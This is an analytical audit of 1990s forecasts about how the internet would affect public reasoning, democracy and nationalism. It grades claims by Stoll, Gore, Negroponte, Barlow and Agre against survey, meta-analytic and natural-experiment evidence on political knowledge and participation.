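# How past forecasts about information technology and public reasoning fared

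## What counts as a forecast, and how this audit scores it

From the early 1990s to the late 2010s, technologists, scholars, politicians and panels of experts published thousands of forecasts about what the internet would do to public life. Many concerned collective epistemics, or public reasoning, which is how well a society finds out what is true, spreads it and acts on it. Optimists expected better-informed voters and nations that understood one another, while pessimists expected rumour, isolation and mutual dislike. Similar forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) followed, and the target dates for some have already passed. Enough time has passed to compare the internet forecasts with events, but doing so requires being clear about what each one claimed.

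That proviso matters even for a forecast that looks simple. On 27 February 1995 Newsweek published an essay by Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who had been online for two decades. In a passage recorded in Elon University's archive of such statements, Stoll listed the visions then in fashion, among them electronic town meetings and networks that would make government more democratic, and dismissed them as "baloney". He then claimed in one sentence that "no online database will replace your daily newspaper", that no CD-ROM can stand in for a competent teacher, and that no computer network will change how government works.

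*The Web Isn't Nirvana* (The Rumpus, 2015) judged Clifford Stoll's essay "wrong on all counts." The news site TheWrap put it among the worst-aged opinions of its kind. According to the online biography *Clifford Stoll*, Stoll himself called it a "howler" in a 2010 comment. However, *Clifford Stoll was right, the web isn't nirvana* (Techaeris, 2021) gives the opposite verdict in its title.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "replace". In *Why has the Internet changed so little?*, an essay for openDemocracy, James Curran, a professor of communications at Goldsmiths, University of London, gives figures that support both sides. The number of journalists employed in the United States fell by 26% between 2000 and 2009, but nine of the ten most visited newspaper websites in the world in 2010–11 belonged to news organisations older than the internet. Stoll's forecast was holding up at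 that point if "newspaper" means an organisation that reports news, but not if it means a printed paper with a healthy staff. His claim about teachers is true but uninformative, since the CD-ROM went out of use and teachers did not. He gave no date for his claim about government and named no feature of it that would stay the same, so one grader can count online tax returns as a change and another can dismiss them.

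### The outcomes in question

A forecast about public reasoning needs an outcome that two people could independently recognise. Misinformation means false or misleading claims, whether or not anyone spreads them on purpose. Belief convergence means people's beliefs or values become more alike over time; the opposite is divergence. Neither is good or bad in itself, since a population can converge on an error.

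"Polarization" can mean issue polarization, which is growing disagreement about policy between supporters of opposing parties, or affective polarization, which is growing dislike between them. A forecast that the internet will "polarize" people may be right about one and wrong about the other, because the two groups can keep the same views on taxes and immigration while each comes to regard the other as dishonest. Forecasters have often blamed either echo chambers or filter bubbles. In an echo chamber, people meet mostly views they already hold, usually by their own choice. In a filter bubble, software that personalizes what people see causes the same narrowing.

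### From the telephone to the internet

Technology assessment is the study of what a technology is likely to do to society. Retrospective technology assessment collects past forecasts about a technology and compares them with the outcome. *A retrospective technology assessment* (Coates and Finn, 1979) applied this method to the transatlantic telegraph cable of 1866. Ithiel de Sola Pool's *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), which studied 186 forecasts spanning 65 years, was the model for later work on the internet.

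Pool, a political scientist, asked what separated good forecasts from bad ones. He tentatively concluded that the best tended to come from people who weighed the technical possibilities and the market together. The forecasts he collected sound familiar now. According to Elon University's history of telephone predictions, they include more democracy, less loneliness, world peace, and help for both criminals and the police. John J. Carty, a chief engineer at AT&T, wrote that a world telephone system would join all the people of the earth "into one brotherhood".

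Pool also sorted forecasts by their logical form, and the sorting carries over directly to the internet:

- Type A: people will use the technology in manner x.
- Type B: people will use it in manner x, and society will change in manner y.
- Type C: with wide use, society will change in manner x.
- Type D: anything else.

Usage figures can settle a Type A forecast. Types B and C also need evidence about society and some way of connecting any social change to the technology. They may also be harder to get right. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself.

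Book, Frontani and colleagues applied Pool's procedure to predictions about the internet in *Forecasting the Internet* (2002). They searched a press database for predictions made between 1993 and 1995, concentrating on The New York Times and Wired magazine. With additions from other newspapers, popular magazines and Nicholas Negroponte's book *Being Digital*, they collected 244 statements. They recorded who made each statement, what field it concerned and which of Pool's types it fitted, and grouped the statements under nine themes, such as the transformation of society, the economy and schools. Most of Pool's telephone forecasts were about economics, whereas the internet forecasts leaned towards the exchange of ideas. Some of the best-known internet forecasters, including John Perry Barlow and Esther Dyson, expected free exchange online to help people find the truth.

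Book and colleagues declined to grade any of this because, they explained, most of the statements were worded in a way that made measurement impossible. Negroponte had forecast that software agents would assemble a personal electronic newspaper for each user. Some users had done this, but it was unclear how many would make him right. Few forecasters gave dates, preferring phrases like "in the years ahead". Negroponte was an exception when he guessed that a billion people would be online by 2000, and he was widely criticized for it, though a grader needs a number and a year. Book and colleagues did not entirely keep to their refusal to grade. After quoting Stoll's sentence and other doubts from the press, they added flatly that the journalists were wrong.

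A larger collection, Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database*, followed in 2003. It holds more than 4,200 statements made by about 1,000 people between 1990 and 1995. Janna Anderson, a professor at Elon, led the work with 65 undergraduates. They spent a month identifying 200 prominent internet figures, then eight months searching for those names in books, periodicals and news databases, and kept any prediction they found, whoever had made it. Elon calls the database only a sample, says it slightly over-represents people who wrote predictive books, such as Bill Gates and Negroponte, and describes its sorting of people by expertise as subjective. The database does not classify the statements as accurate or inaccurate, because in 2003 it was too soon to tell for most of them.

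Both collections are therefore good evidence of what people expected and no evidence of how often they were right.

### Curran's check of four sets of predictions

Curran graded four sets of claims from the 1990s and after (that the internet would promote global understanding, spread democracy, transform the economy and renew journalism) and concluded that all four had failed. His openDemocracy essay gives evidence on three of them. On global understanding, he pointed out that only 30% of the world's people were online in 2011 and that about 15% understood English, the nearest thing to a shared online language. The internet also carried organised hatred, and he noted that the white-supremacist site Stormfront had 52,566 active users in 2005. He cited rising concentration as evidence against the claim that small firms would compete on equal terms. The four largest American computer and software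 stores raised their market share from 35% to 73% between 1997 and 2007. In journalism, the top 7% of news and information sites drew 80% of the traffic, and older news organisations controlled two-thirds of those top sites.

Curran, Fenton and Freedman gave two reasons why the forecasts about democracy failed. Authoritarian governments usually found ways to control the internet, and elsewhere citizens' alienation from politics limited what it could do. Curran argued more generally that forecasters had inferred the internet's consequences from its global reach, low cost and interactivity, and had ignored the society that would use it. He wrote that society influenced the internet more than the internet influenced society.

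Curran's critical point about context is persuasive and his examples support it, but his verdicts are less secure. Hájek (2013), reviewing *Misunderstanding the Internet*, in which Curran made the same case, noted that many would object that its Marxist approach replaced one myth with another. Curran's evidence on journalism raises a plainer problem, because he attributed staff cuts and hurried reporting partly to the internet drawing advertising away from the press. If so, the internet changed journalism a great deal, in a direction the optimists had not forecast, which is a different finding from "changed so little". Some of his other figures soon went out of date, as he half expected. For example, online sales made up 7% of British sales turnover in 2007, and he thought that share would almost certainly grow.

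A forecast can be wrong about whether a change will happen, its direction, or its cause. The rules below distinguish these errors, because a single mark of "wrong" would not show which kind of error occurred.

### The rules

A statement counts as a forecast if a named person or organisation published it on a known date, before the outcome, and it says that information technology will change how people learn, form beliefs, argue or govern themselves. Predictions of no change also count, so this audit includes Stoll. Hopes about what the internet *should* do and descriptions of the present do not count.

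Each claim in a compound forecast gets its own verdict. Vern Ehlers, a Republican politician whom Curran quotes, said in 1995 that the internet would create a community of "informed, interacting, and tolerant world citizens". People might well interact more without becoming more tolerant, and a single grade would have to average those two results.

A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition holds. Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT quoted by Book and colleagues, warned that the technology would widen the gap between rich and poor much further if "left to its own devices". Where governments stepped in to expand access, the condition did not hold, so a narrower gap there would not refute his forecast.

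Each claim then receives a trend verdict on whether the forecast change happened, for whatever reason, and a cause verdict on whether the internet or AI caused it.

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Trend: borne out | The change happened, at about the size and time stated |
| Trend: partly borne out | It happened only in some places or groups, or on a clearly smaller scale |
| Trend: failed | It did not happen, or the reverse did |
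| Trend: unresolved | The date has not arrived, the evidence is missing, or the wording allows no test |
| Cause: supported | Studies able to separate the technology from other influences find the effect |
| Cause: contested | Sound studies disagree, or find the effect in some settings and not in others |
| Cause: unsupported | Sound evidence is absent, or shows little or no effect |

On this scale, Stoll's claim about newspapers is partly borne out. His claim about teachers is borne out, though that may not tell us much. His claim about government is unresolved because of its wording. Stoll also predicted that networks would not make government more democratic, and that forecast is a better one to grade because researchers measure democracy.

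Verdicts about cause are usually harder to reach. Curran observed that of six Arab countries with uprisings in 2011, only Bahrain ranked among the region's top five for Facebook and internet use. That counts against the simple claim that more internet use leads to more revolt, but it cannot show what online organising added in Egypt. Better evidence comes from random assignment or from a natural experiment, which replaces random assignment with an accident of history, such as where engineers laid cables first. Sometimes even long hindsight does not help. Graham Rayman's undated article on the telephone debate reports that Claude Fischer of the University of California studied early telephone use in detail and judged it impossible to prove that any of the grand social effects had occurred. Fischer wrote that Americans used the telephone to pursue "their characteristic ways of life" more vigorously.

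A few forecasts state a probability, and for these there is a more exact measure. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For a forecast of 80%:

- the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- the event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. A single score is weak evidence of skill, so graders average the score over many forecasts. Squaring the error also gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they actually believe. If an event's true chance is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q.

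In *What Next?*, Etheredge (1997) recalls Pool's joke about an analyst facing three possible outcomes with chances of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Pool said the analyst should predict the third outcome and also predict that the prediction will be wrong. An analyst who announces the third outcome as a certainty has an expected Brier score of 0.6. Giving it a 40% chance lowers the expected score to 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from saying 50%, which fairly reflects how little the analyst knows. Most forecasts of the 1990s came without probabilities and cannot be scored this way. The percentages from a canvassing, an opt-in survey of invited experts that represents only those who answered, cannot be scored this way either, because 60% of respondents expecting a change does not mean the change has a 60% chance of happening.

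### Where the verdicts can mislead

Famous forecasts are not a random sample, so a hit rate computed from them would reflect how they were selected as much as how well the forecasters predicted. Those in the two collections were included because an editor had printed them or their author was already prominent, and *Imagining the Internet* (Anderson, 2005) notes that most voices of the period favoured the new technology. Other forecasts became famous later because they were embarrassing. *'The Internet? Bah!'* (The 1995 Blog, 2015) calls Stoll's essay an online cult classic, a status it gained because it looked so wrong. Some famous blunders may never have happened. Histories of the telephone often repeat a Western Union report that dismissed Bell's invention as "hardly more than a toy", but Elon University warns that some people believe the account is apocryphal.

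Vague forecasts are easy to grade too generously, because a sympathetic reader can nearly always find an event that fits. When Dan Luu graded a group of well-known futurists, he found John Naisbitt's predictions too vague to score, though he judged Naisbitt's broad picture more favourably. Marking such forecasts "unresolved" is safer, even when the forecaster seems to have noticed a real trend.

Knowing how things turned out also changes which parts of a forecast stand out. Stoll's 1995 essay scoffed at online shopping and also called the internet "one big ocean of unedited data" without editors, reviewers or critics. Which remark a grader remembers depends on whether they have Amazon or misinformation in mind. Deciding what would count as failure before looking at the evidence helps, but anyone grading a forecast from 1995 already knows what happened afterward.

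Forecasts can also alter what they predict. Book and colleagues argue that the visions of the early 1990s set an agenda for inventors. In their history, for example, Marc Andreessen thought the web could become a mass medium, then led the team that built a commercial browser for it, and within ten months his company reported 1.1 million users. Warnings can also prompt people to prevent the predicted outcome. A National Academies text on technology forecasting therefore holds that a forecast need not be accurate to be successful. Failed warnings are hard to grade because the trend alone doesn't show which were mistaken and which may have failed because people heeded them.

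## 1990 to 1996: forecasts of better-informed and more active citizens

In the early 1990s, when few households had been online, some American politicians, broadcasters and technologists forecast that computer networks would give democracies better-informed and more active citizens. Most treated these as a single improvement, but they need separate tests, because some people vote without knowing who runs the legislature and others follow politics closely without taking part.

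### What the optimists forecast

The best-known of these forecasts came from Al Gore, then vice president of the United States. On 21 March 1994, he asked a conference in Buenos Aires to help build a "Global Information Infrastructure", a worldwide network of networks (Gore 1994, *Remarks prepared for delivery by U.S. Vice President Al Gore*). He forecast that it would promote democracy by "greatly enhancing the participation of citizens in decision-making", and he foresaw "a new Athenian Age of democracy" in the forums it would create. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which hosted the conference, calls this a landmark speech.

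Gore explained his reasoning by comparing democracy to a parallel computer. Older mainframes had one processor that solved problems a step at a time. Newer parallel machines had hundreds or thousands of small processors, each working on a piece of the problem, and together they outperformed the best single processor. In Gore's account, citizens are like the small processors. They take in information, reach conclusions and express them in speech and votes, and the system combines the results. Giving every citizen more information should therefore improve the outcome. But citizens, unlike processors, may ignore the information they receive.

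In *The Electronic Republic* (1995), Lawrence Grossman, a former president of NBC News and of the Public Broadcasting Service, expected Americans to use interactive media to weigh in on public business day by day, until the public became something like a fourth branch of government. He worried about hasty majorities and did not think this would go well by itself. He wanted better civic education, so part of his forecast is conditional.

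Nicholas Negroponte, the founding director of MIT's Media Lab, made a vaguer forecast. In *Being Digital* (1995) he wrote that digital technology would decentralize, globalize, harmonize and empower. He expected empowerment, the part that concerns citizens, to come from a generation that grew up with easy access to information and the means to act on it.

John Perry Barlow, a lyricist for the Grateful Dead and a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* in Davos on 8 February 1996. On the same day, President Clinton signed a telecommunications law that restricted indecent material online. Barlow told governments they had no sovereignty over the network. He announced a world where anyone, anywhere could express any belief "without fear of being coerced into silence or conformity". That claim about speech can be graded, although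 much of the declaration is a manifesto and can't be.

Less famous forecasters were often more careful. Hans Klein, then completing a doctorate at MIT, told an Internet Society conference in June 1995 that the internet let many people talk to many people, so activists who shared a concern could agree on an agenda without gathering in one place. Elon University records his conclusion that this "could lead to an increase in citizen participation and oversight of government". Klein deserves credit for describing a specific mechanism, but he said only that it "could" have this effect, so no later event could prove his forecast wrong.

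### Access and interest

All of these forecasts rest on the same reasoning. Networks make it easier to get political information and to express political views. People therefore learn more and speak up more, and governments have to answer to a better-informed and more active public.

The weakest step in this argument is the inference that cheaper information would make citizens better informed. Making something cheaper raises consumption among people who wanted it but could not get it. It has little effect on people who could already get it free and chose something else, and Americans in 1994 could already watch a free news bulletin every evening.

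Gore's list of obstacles shows he assumed that people would use the network if they had access. He wanted service at affordable prices, in every location, for people with disabilities, and with training for those who did not know how to use it. He pointed out that the 24 countries of the OECD, a club of mostly rich states, had 16% of the world's population and 70% of its telephone mainlines. He did not list lack of interest as an obstacle, although he came close when he described the goal as a conversation in which "everyone who wants can have his or her say". Two years later, in *Basic Principles for Building an Information Society*, Gore (1996) wrote that the network would let the remotest village browse the most advanced library, but he did not consider how many villagers would choose to do so.

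Scholars made a similar assumption. Ess (2018), in *Democracy and the Internet*, recalls a widespread belief that the new media would inevitably "democratise", and traces it to theories of deliberative democracy, in which citizens reason together in a shared public sphere. Deliberation would require even more of citizens than Gore did, since it takes more effort than reading.

### The doubters

Clifford Stoll's most famous mistakes are in his 1995 Newsweek essay, and the worst concern commerce. He laughed at Negroponte's forecast that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet. He noted that his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month, that there was no trustworthy way to send money online, and that the network lacked salespeople. These observations were fair in 1995, but Stoll treated the defects as permanent when engineers and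 companies were already working on them.

Some of Stoll's complaints about information have the same fault. He had searched for the date of the Battle of Trafalgar and found a schoolchild's essay, a broken game and a picture of a monument. Better search engines soon made that question trivial to answer, but they did less to address his underlying complaint that nobody had checked the information on the network.

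Stoll's best evidence against the optimists came from a local election. A candidate for county executive in Westchester County, New York, had put every press release and position paper on an electronic bulletin board. The county was affluent and full of computer companies, yet Stoll reported that fewer than 30 voters logged in. The material was available and hardly anyone used it, a possibility Gore had left out. But one campaign proves little, and many voters in 1995 had no modem.

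Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing, doubted the optimists for a different reason. He said in 1994 that people have no natural defences against "fat, sugar, salt, alcohol, alkaloids – or media", a remark collected in Elon University's *The Top 25 Brief But Biting Internet Quotes of 1990-1995*. On that view, an abundance of media could itself be a problem, and good results would depend on design and education.

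Philip Agre, a professor of information studies at the University of California, Los Angeles, offered the most developed alternative, though he had started out hopeful. Elon University records that in March 1994, the month of Gore's speech, Agre told a conference in Chicago that he saw the possibility of a "renaissance of democracy". Even then, he based this hope on a revival of practical communication skills as well as on computer networks, and thought American democracy was ailing for reasons unrelated to technology.

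In a December 1999 workshop paper on foreign policy, Agre (1999) turned this caution into a model. He rejected technological determinism, which he split into the belief that technology develops by its own logic whatever society does and the belief that its effects on a society do not depend on that society. He proposed an amplification model instead. People can use the internet only in ways they can imagine and that fit their existing motives, habits and relationships, so it strengthens existing forces. It strengthens some more than others, and if that upsets the balance that held an institution together, the institution may break down and something new may replace it.

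This model predicts that people who follow politics keenly will gain more from the internet than people who are indifferent to it, and that the same technology will have different effects in different places. Its weakness is that nearly any outcome can be described afterwards as the amplification of something. Agre partly admitted this when he wrote that a sceptic could usually dismiss any particular example as nothing new. He also made narrower claims that have held up less well. He thought the internet was a poor tool for building a political movement, though a good one for keeping trained activists informed. He believed messages could not travel far, because forwarding an email once or twice added so many markers and headers that it became unreadable.

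### Did citizens become better informed?

Pew Research Center's *What Americans Know* (2007) is the most direct check on whether citizens became better informed. In February 2007, Pew telephoned 1,502 American adults and asked nine questions that matched, or roughly matched, questions from surveys between 1989 and 1994. The share who could name the vice president fell from 74% to 69%, and the share who could name their governor fell from 74% to 66%. The share who knew which party controlled the House of Representatives rose from 68% to 76%. The largest changes were on questions about individuals. In 2007, 49% could identify the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, compared with 14% for Tom Foley in 1989, while the share who could identify an official on trial in a White House scandal fell from 60% to 29%.

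Across the nine questions, an average of 51% of answers were correct in the earlier surveys and 50% in 2007. The difference is within the 2007 survey's margin of error of 3 percentage points. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Fourth of July* rightly rejected some commentators' view that the falls on individual questions meant Americans were getting more ignorant. But the optimists' forecast still failed, because they had predicted an improvement.

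The forecast was wrong about the trend, but the surveys are much weaker evidence about the cause. The questions depended heavily on what was in the news, and cable television had also spread between the surveys. Education levels had risen a great deal, and in 2007 63% of college graduates were among the best-informed third of the sample, compared with 20% of people who had gone no further than high school. If education itself makes people better informed, knowledge should have risen even without the internet, so something must have been pulling it down. But college graduates may mostly be people who would have been better informed anyway. The survey can't show which explanation is right. It also tested recall, which is a demanding standard. In the survey, 36% could name Vladimir Putin as Russia's president unprompted, while 60% picked him from a list in a separate poll.

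The Pew Research Center figures most relevant to the optimists' assumption are about how much people enjoyed the news. In the best-informed third, 69% said they enjoyed keeping up with the news "a lot", compared with 16% in the least-informed third. Going online for politics did not guarantee that people were well informed either. Regular users of major newspaper websites were well above average in knowledge, but regular readers of blogs that discussed the news were about as likely as anyone else to be in the top third.

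In *News vs. Entertainment* (2005) and later in *Post-Broadcast Democracy* (2007), the political scientist Markus Prior explained how a flat average could hide a large change. In the 1960s and 1970s, the American networks all showed news at about the same hour, so people who wanted to watch television in the early evening saw the news whether they cared for it or not, and learned something. Cable and then the internet let people who liked news get it all day and people who preferred entertainment avoid it altogether. Prior asked Americans which kinds of programme they preferred and tested what they knew. Preference made much more difference to what people knew if they had cable and internet access. With that access, news fans knew more, entertainment fans knew less, and the gap in voting between them widened as well.

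Suppose, for example, that half the public likes news and scores 60 on a test, while the other half scores 40. If more choice moves the groups to 70 and 30, the average is still 50 but the gap has doubled. Prior's evidence does not separate the internet's effects from cable's, and his comparisons rest on surveys. But his account explains why the optimists could be right about keen citizens and wrong about the country as a whole. It is also much closer to what Agre's model implies than to what Gore expected.

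Studies that can establish cause and effect support the optimists somewhat more. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media*, by Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues (2022), is the largest collection of them, and it includes several in which digital media raised political knowledge and one in which knowledge fell. In one of these studies, Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid a random group of American Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left knew less about current news afterwards, a modest loss of about 0.19 standard deviations. In another American study, faster download speeds led people to search for politics more and to know more about it.

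The benefit depends on the service and on the person. In a Dutch panel study in the review, politically interested people learned from using Twitter, while Facebook use had the opposite effect. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues describe a "news-finds-me" effect, in which social media users who expect important news to reach them stop looking for it and end up knowing less. Lisa Oswald, who co-led the review and reprinted it in a dissertation, similarly writes in *Public Discourse in Online Environments* (2023) that internet access as a whole mostly goes with more political knowledge, while social media use has some negative effects.

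These gains are compatible with Pew's flat trend. An experiment that removes Facebook for a month leaves other media unchanged, so it measures only what Facebook adds after years in which newspapers shrank and audiences moved online. The optimists were forecasting the effect of that whole change, including Facebook.

### Did citizens become more active?

Voting is the easiest form of participation to count, and its long-run trends are mixed. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that tracks elections, calculated in 2016 that average turnout worldwide had fallen from about 76% in the 1980s to about 66% in 2011–2015. In the United States, turnout rose from roughly half of eligible voters in 1996 to about two-thirds in 2020. Too many other things changed over those decades for either trend to be strong evidence of the internet's effect.

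Natural experiments with broadband give better evidence. *E-lections* (2014), by Oliver Falck, Robert Gold and Stephan Heblich, compares German towns just inside and just outside the reach of early broadband. The service ran over copper telephone lines, and the signal was too weak to use beyond about 4.2 kilometres from the exchange. Engineers had sited the exchanges decades earlier for voice calls, so which side of the limit a town fell on had little to do with its politics. Falck and colleagues found that broadband slightly lowered turnout and gave no party a systematic advantage. They found no such effect when they ran the same test on elections from before the internet, which makes it less likely that the towns differed all along.

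Filippo Campante, Ruben Durante and Francesco Sobbrio applied a similar idea to Italy in *Politics 2.0* (2018), using each municipality's distance from the larger exchanges that broadband required. At first broadband reduced turnout in national elections there too, mainly because voters at the ideological extremes stayed home, but in the same years it encouraged other political activity, online and offline. By the 2013 election the effect on turnout had reversed. The Five Star Movement, which the comedian Beppe Grillo had built through a blog and local meetings arranged online, brought disaffected people back to the polls.

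A study that stopped before 2013 would have concluded that broadband reduces voting in Italy. The result also partly supports Agre. The early withdrawal from voting looks like amplified discontent, and the new party looks like the kind of new institution he expected to appear later. But Grillo used the internet to build a movement, and Agre had thought it was bad for that purpose.

Studies in the Oswald dissertation's chart of causal evidence also disagree. Samuele Poy and Simone Schüller (2020) found that broadband raised turnout in Italy, while Andrea Geraci and colleagues (2022), using distance from telephone exchanges in Britain, found that it reduced political participation. Robert Bond and colleagues (2012) ran an experiment on 61 million American Facebook users on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. A reminder to vote that showed the faces of friends who had already voted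 raised turnout by about 0.4 of a percentage point compared with no message. Across a whole country that adds many votes, but it falls far short of the predicted Athenian Age.

Survey results are more encouraging. The sociologist Shelley Boulianne has pooled them several times. In *Does Internet Use Affect Engagement?* (2009), she combined 166 estimates from 38 studies and found a small positive average relationship between internet use and political engagement. In her 2015 meta-analysis of 36 studies of social media, more than 80% of the coefficients were positive, but only about half were statistically significant. Her 2020 meta-analysis of about 300 studies from 50 countries found that the relationship had strengthened over time.

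Politically active people have more reason to go online for politics, so a survey taken at one moment can show a link between internet use and political activity even if the internet has no effect. Boulianne's 2015 results are consistent with this, since studies that followed the same people over time were less likely than one-off surveys to find a significant positive link. The average relationship is probably partly real, but how much of it the internet caused is much less certain. Experts canvassed in 2004 were already divided over whether civic involvement would rise at all.

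### What 496 studies add up to

Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues tried to assess all such evidence together. They searched two academic databases and found 3,509 articles published before 15 September 2021. After screening and a check against earlier reviews, they kept 496. From these they extracted 354 associations between digital media use and one of ten political outcomes, and classified each as beneficial to democracy, detrimental or neither. For example, they counted more hate speech among heavier users as detrimental and more voting as beneficial.

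The table gives the direction of most findings for each outcome. The counts are minimums, found by adding up the most common measures that Oswald lists under each heading.

| Outcome | Measurements, at least | Direction of most findings |
|---|---|---|
| Political participation | 154 | Beneficial |
| Exposure to varied news | 64 | Beneficial, less consistently |
| Polarization | 52 | Detrimental |
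| Political knowledge | 48 | Beneficial, less consistently |
| Like-minded social networks | 46 | Detrimental, less consistently |
| Misinformation | 38 | Detrimental |
| Populism | 30 | Detrimental |
| Trust | 25 | Detrimental |
| Political expression | 24 | Split |
| Hate | 18 | Detrimental |

The largest group of beneficial findings, 87 in all, concerns participation and makes up about a quarter of all the associations. These findings support the optimists' forecast of more active citizens, while the support for their forecast of better-informed citizens is weaker. The optimists did not forecast the loss of trust or the polarization, which a later section examines.

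Counting only the direction of each effect gives a tiny effect the same weight as a large one, but the studies used such different methods that Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues could not calculate average effect sizes. Only 24 articles could support claims about cause. Their findings mostly matched the rest, pointing to more participation and knowledge but also more polarization and less trust.

The beneficial findings may also be weaker than they look. For outcomes such as participation and knowledge, studies that did not share their data reported 103 beneficial associations and 33 detrimental ones, so about three-quarters were favourable. Studies that did share their data reported 19 and 14. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues suggest an innocent explanation, that participation research relies on surveys and survey researchers often don't publish their data. Studies with large random samples also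 tended to report fewer beneficial results. Null results were scarce, perhaps because journals seldom print them, and an appeal to researchers for suitable unpublished work produced none.

The review's other main finding is that most of the beneficial effects came from emerging democracies in South America, Africa and South Asia, while the detrimental ones came mainly from Europe and the United States, and partly from Russia. This difference may be real, because people whose governments control the press have more to gain from another source of news. Gore's assumption about access is plainly reasonable only in that setting.

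Some of the contrast may arise because researchers studied different activities. Most causal studies of participation in established democracies were about voting, while most of those elsewhere were about protest. The search found no causal study of participation in the authoritarian states of Africa or the Middle East. Whether a change counts as good or bad also depends on the country. A fall in trust in government is a warning sign in Denmark but may be the beginning of reform in a dictatorship.

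A separate team, Xia, Ye and Debnath (2025), reproduced the review's main results in *A Comment on "A Systematic Review of Worldwide Causal and Correlational Evidence"* and found a few coding errors that did not affect them. They then screened 2,567 newer papers, added the 110 that met the original criteria, and reached the same conclusions with evidence up to March 2024. This is good reason to trust the review's counting but weaker reason to trust the studies it counted, because a replication that follows the same rules is subject to any bias in which studies get published.

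*The evidence is piling up*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release on the replication, is more cautious in its text than in its headline, which says that digital media threatens democracy. In the text, Oswald describes the mounting evidence as correlational and asks "What causes what?", and the institute says it is unclear how far digital media increase knowledge. When the original review appeared, Oswald gave the Hertie School an example of this problem in *Are digital media bad for democracy*, saying that social media may make people more extreme, or extreme people may be the most active users.

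### Verdicts

The optimists were mostly right about access. About two-thirds of the world's people were online by 2024, and people who are online can find political information and publish their views at almost no cost. The verdict is only "partly borne out" because the remaining third were still offline. In the United States, the only case with a direct comparison over time, citizens had not become better informed by 2007. Voter turnout rose in the United States but fell on average worldwide, and the results of causal studies on participation vary by country and date.

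Grossman's forecast of an electronic republic has not come true, since no national government has handed its routine decisions to online votes. Gore's "Athenian Age" is too vague to grade on its own, but if it meant citizens deciding public business directly, it failed too. Barlow's promise of speech without coercion also failed. As Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues note, in 2022 Russia banned most of the social media platforms that bypassed its state-controlled press. Conformity has survived even in freer countries. In a number of the studies Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues collected, people's willingness to voice political opinions online depended on how popular they thought those opinions were.

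Stoll's forecast that networks would not make government more democratic looks better by comparison. The V-Dem Institute, which scores countries on democracy, estimated that by 2021 democracy for the average person in the world had fallen back to its 1989 level. But Stoll expected networks to make little difference either way, and the evidence on trust and polarization suggests they may have had some effect.

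Agre's model fits the evidence best, although it came later than the forecasts it criticised. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues report that who benefited often depended on political interest and news consumption. In Russia, social media increased ethnic hate crime only where nationalist feeling was already strong. The model is rated only "partly borne out" because Italy's new party counts against it and because such a flexible model is hard to disprove.

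| Forecast | Trend | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap information and a public voice for all who want them (Gore, Negroponte) | Partly borne out | Supported |
| Better-informed citizens (Gore, Grossman) | Failed in the United States to 2007; unresolved elsewhere | Contested |
| More active citizens (Gore, Grossman) | Partly borne out | Contested |
| Citizens deciding public business directly (Gore, Grossman) | Failed | Unsupported |
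| Speech without fear of coercion (Barlow) | Failed | Contested |
| Networks will not make government more democratic (Stoll) | Borne out | Contested |
| Networks strengthen forces already present (Agre, 1999) | Partly borne out | Supported |

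## 1995 to 1997: forecasts that the internet would bring beliefs together or divide them

In the mid-1990s, people expected the internet to make voters better informed. Several forecasters also thought that sharing one worldwide network would lead people to understand one another, and that nationalism would fade as a result. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson (1997), two researchers at MIT's business school, were less sure. In *Electronic Communities*, they built a mathematical model in which the same network could unite people or separate them, depending on whom they wanted to talk to.

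### The end of nationalism

Nicholas Negroponte wrote in *Being Digital* (1995) that digital technology could be "a natural force drawing people into greater world harmony". He also forecast that many values of the nation-state would give way to those of "both larger and smaller electronic communities". He gave no date for either change. Elon University records both forecasts.

In November 1997, Negroponte made a forecast with a deadline. *New media and the end of nationalism* (Kluver, 2001) quotes a CNN report in which he predicted that the internet would bring world peace by breaking down national borders, and that in twenty years children used to exploring other countries with a mouse "are not going to know what nationalism is". Part of the quotation reads like a reporter's summary, so his exact words are uncertain, but he repeated the idea in a lecture, *Being Global*, apparently from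 1998. There he called it "really quite likely" that children then at school would not understand nationalism. He was thinking of five-year-olds and looking 20 or 30 years ahead, so the deadline falls between 2017 and 2028.

In the lecture, he argued by analogy. He had gone to multiracial schools and felt that he grew up without any gut understanding of racial issues. His son had gone to mixed-sex schools and had a more sophisticated view of gender. He thought children with online access to the whole world would outgrow nationalism in the same way. He admitted that clicking on a country is "not the same as going there". A bigger weakness of the analogy is that children don't choose their classmates and have to get along with them for years, whereas a child online can leave at any moment.

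Negroponte expected local cultures to thrive rather than become uniform, and he believed that the internet was already reviving Romansh, a Swiss language with about 30,000 speakers. He forecast that nations would become less hostile, which could happen even if their values stayed far apart.

Michael Dertouzos, an MIT computer scientist, made a milder claim in 1997. Kluver quotes him as writing that any new channel of communication was "likely to contribute to increased understanding hence greater peace". Harley Hahn, a writer quoted in James Curran's openDemocracy essay, had called the internet "our best hope" for everybody getting along. This report does not judge whether Hahn was right, because his remark expresses a hope.

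In *Two Things* (1997), Stephen Downes, a Canadian education specialist, agreed that Negroponte was probably right about peace, but for a different reason. He expected people to see themselves differently, but he did not expect human nature to change or contact with foreigners to end wars by itself. As a child near Montreal, he had thought of himself as English in a sea of French, and later as a Canadian above all. By 1997 he also thought of himself as a Unix user and a Taoist, among other things. He reasoned that people with many identities and friends in many places have more to lose from violence, so they will be slower to turn to it.

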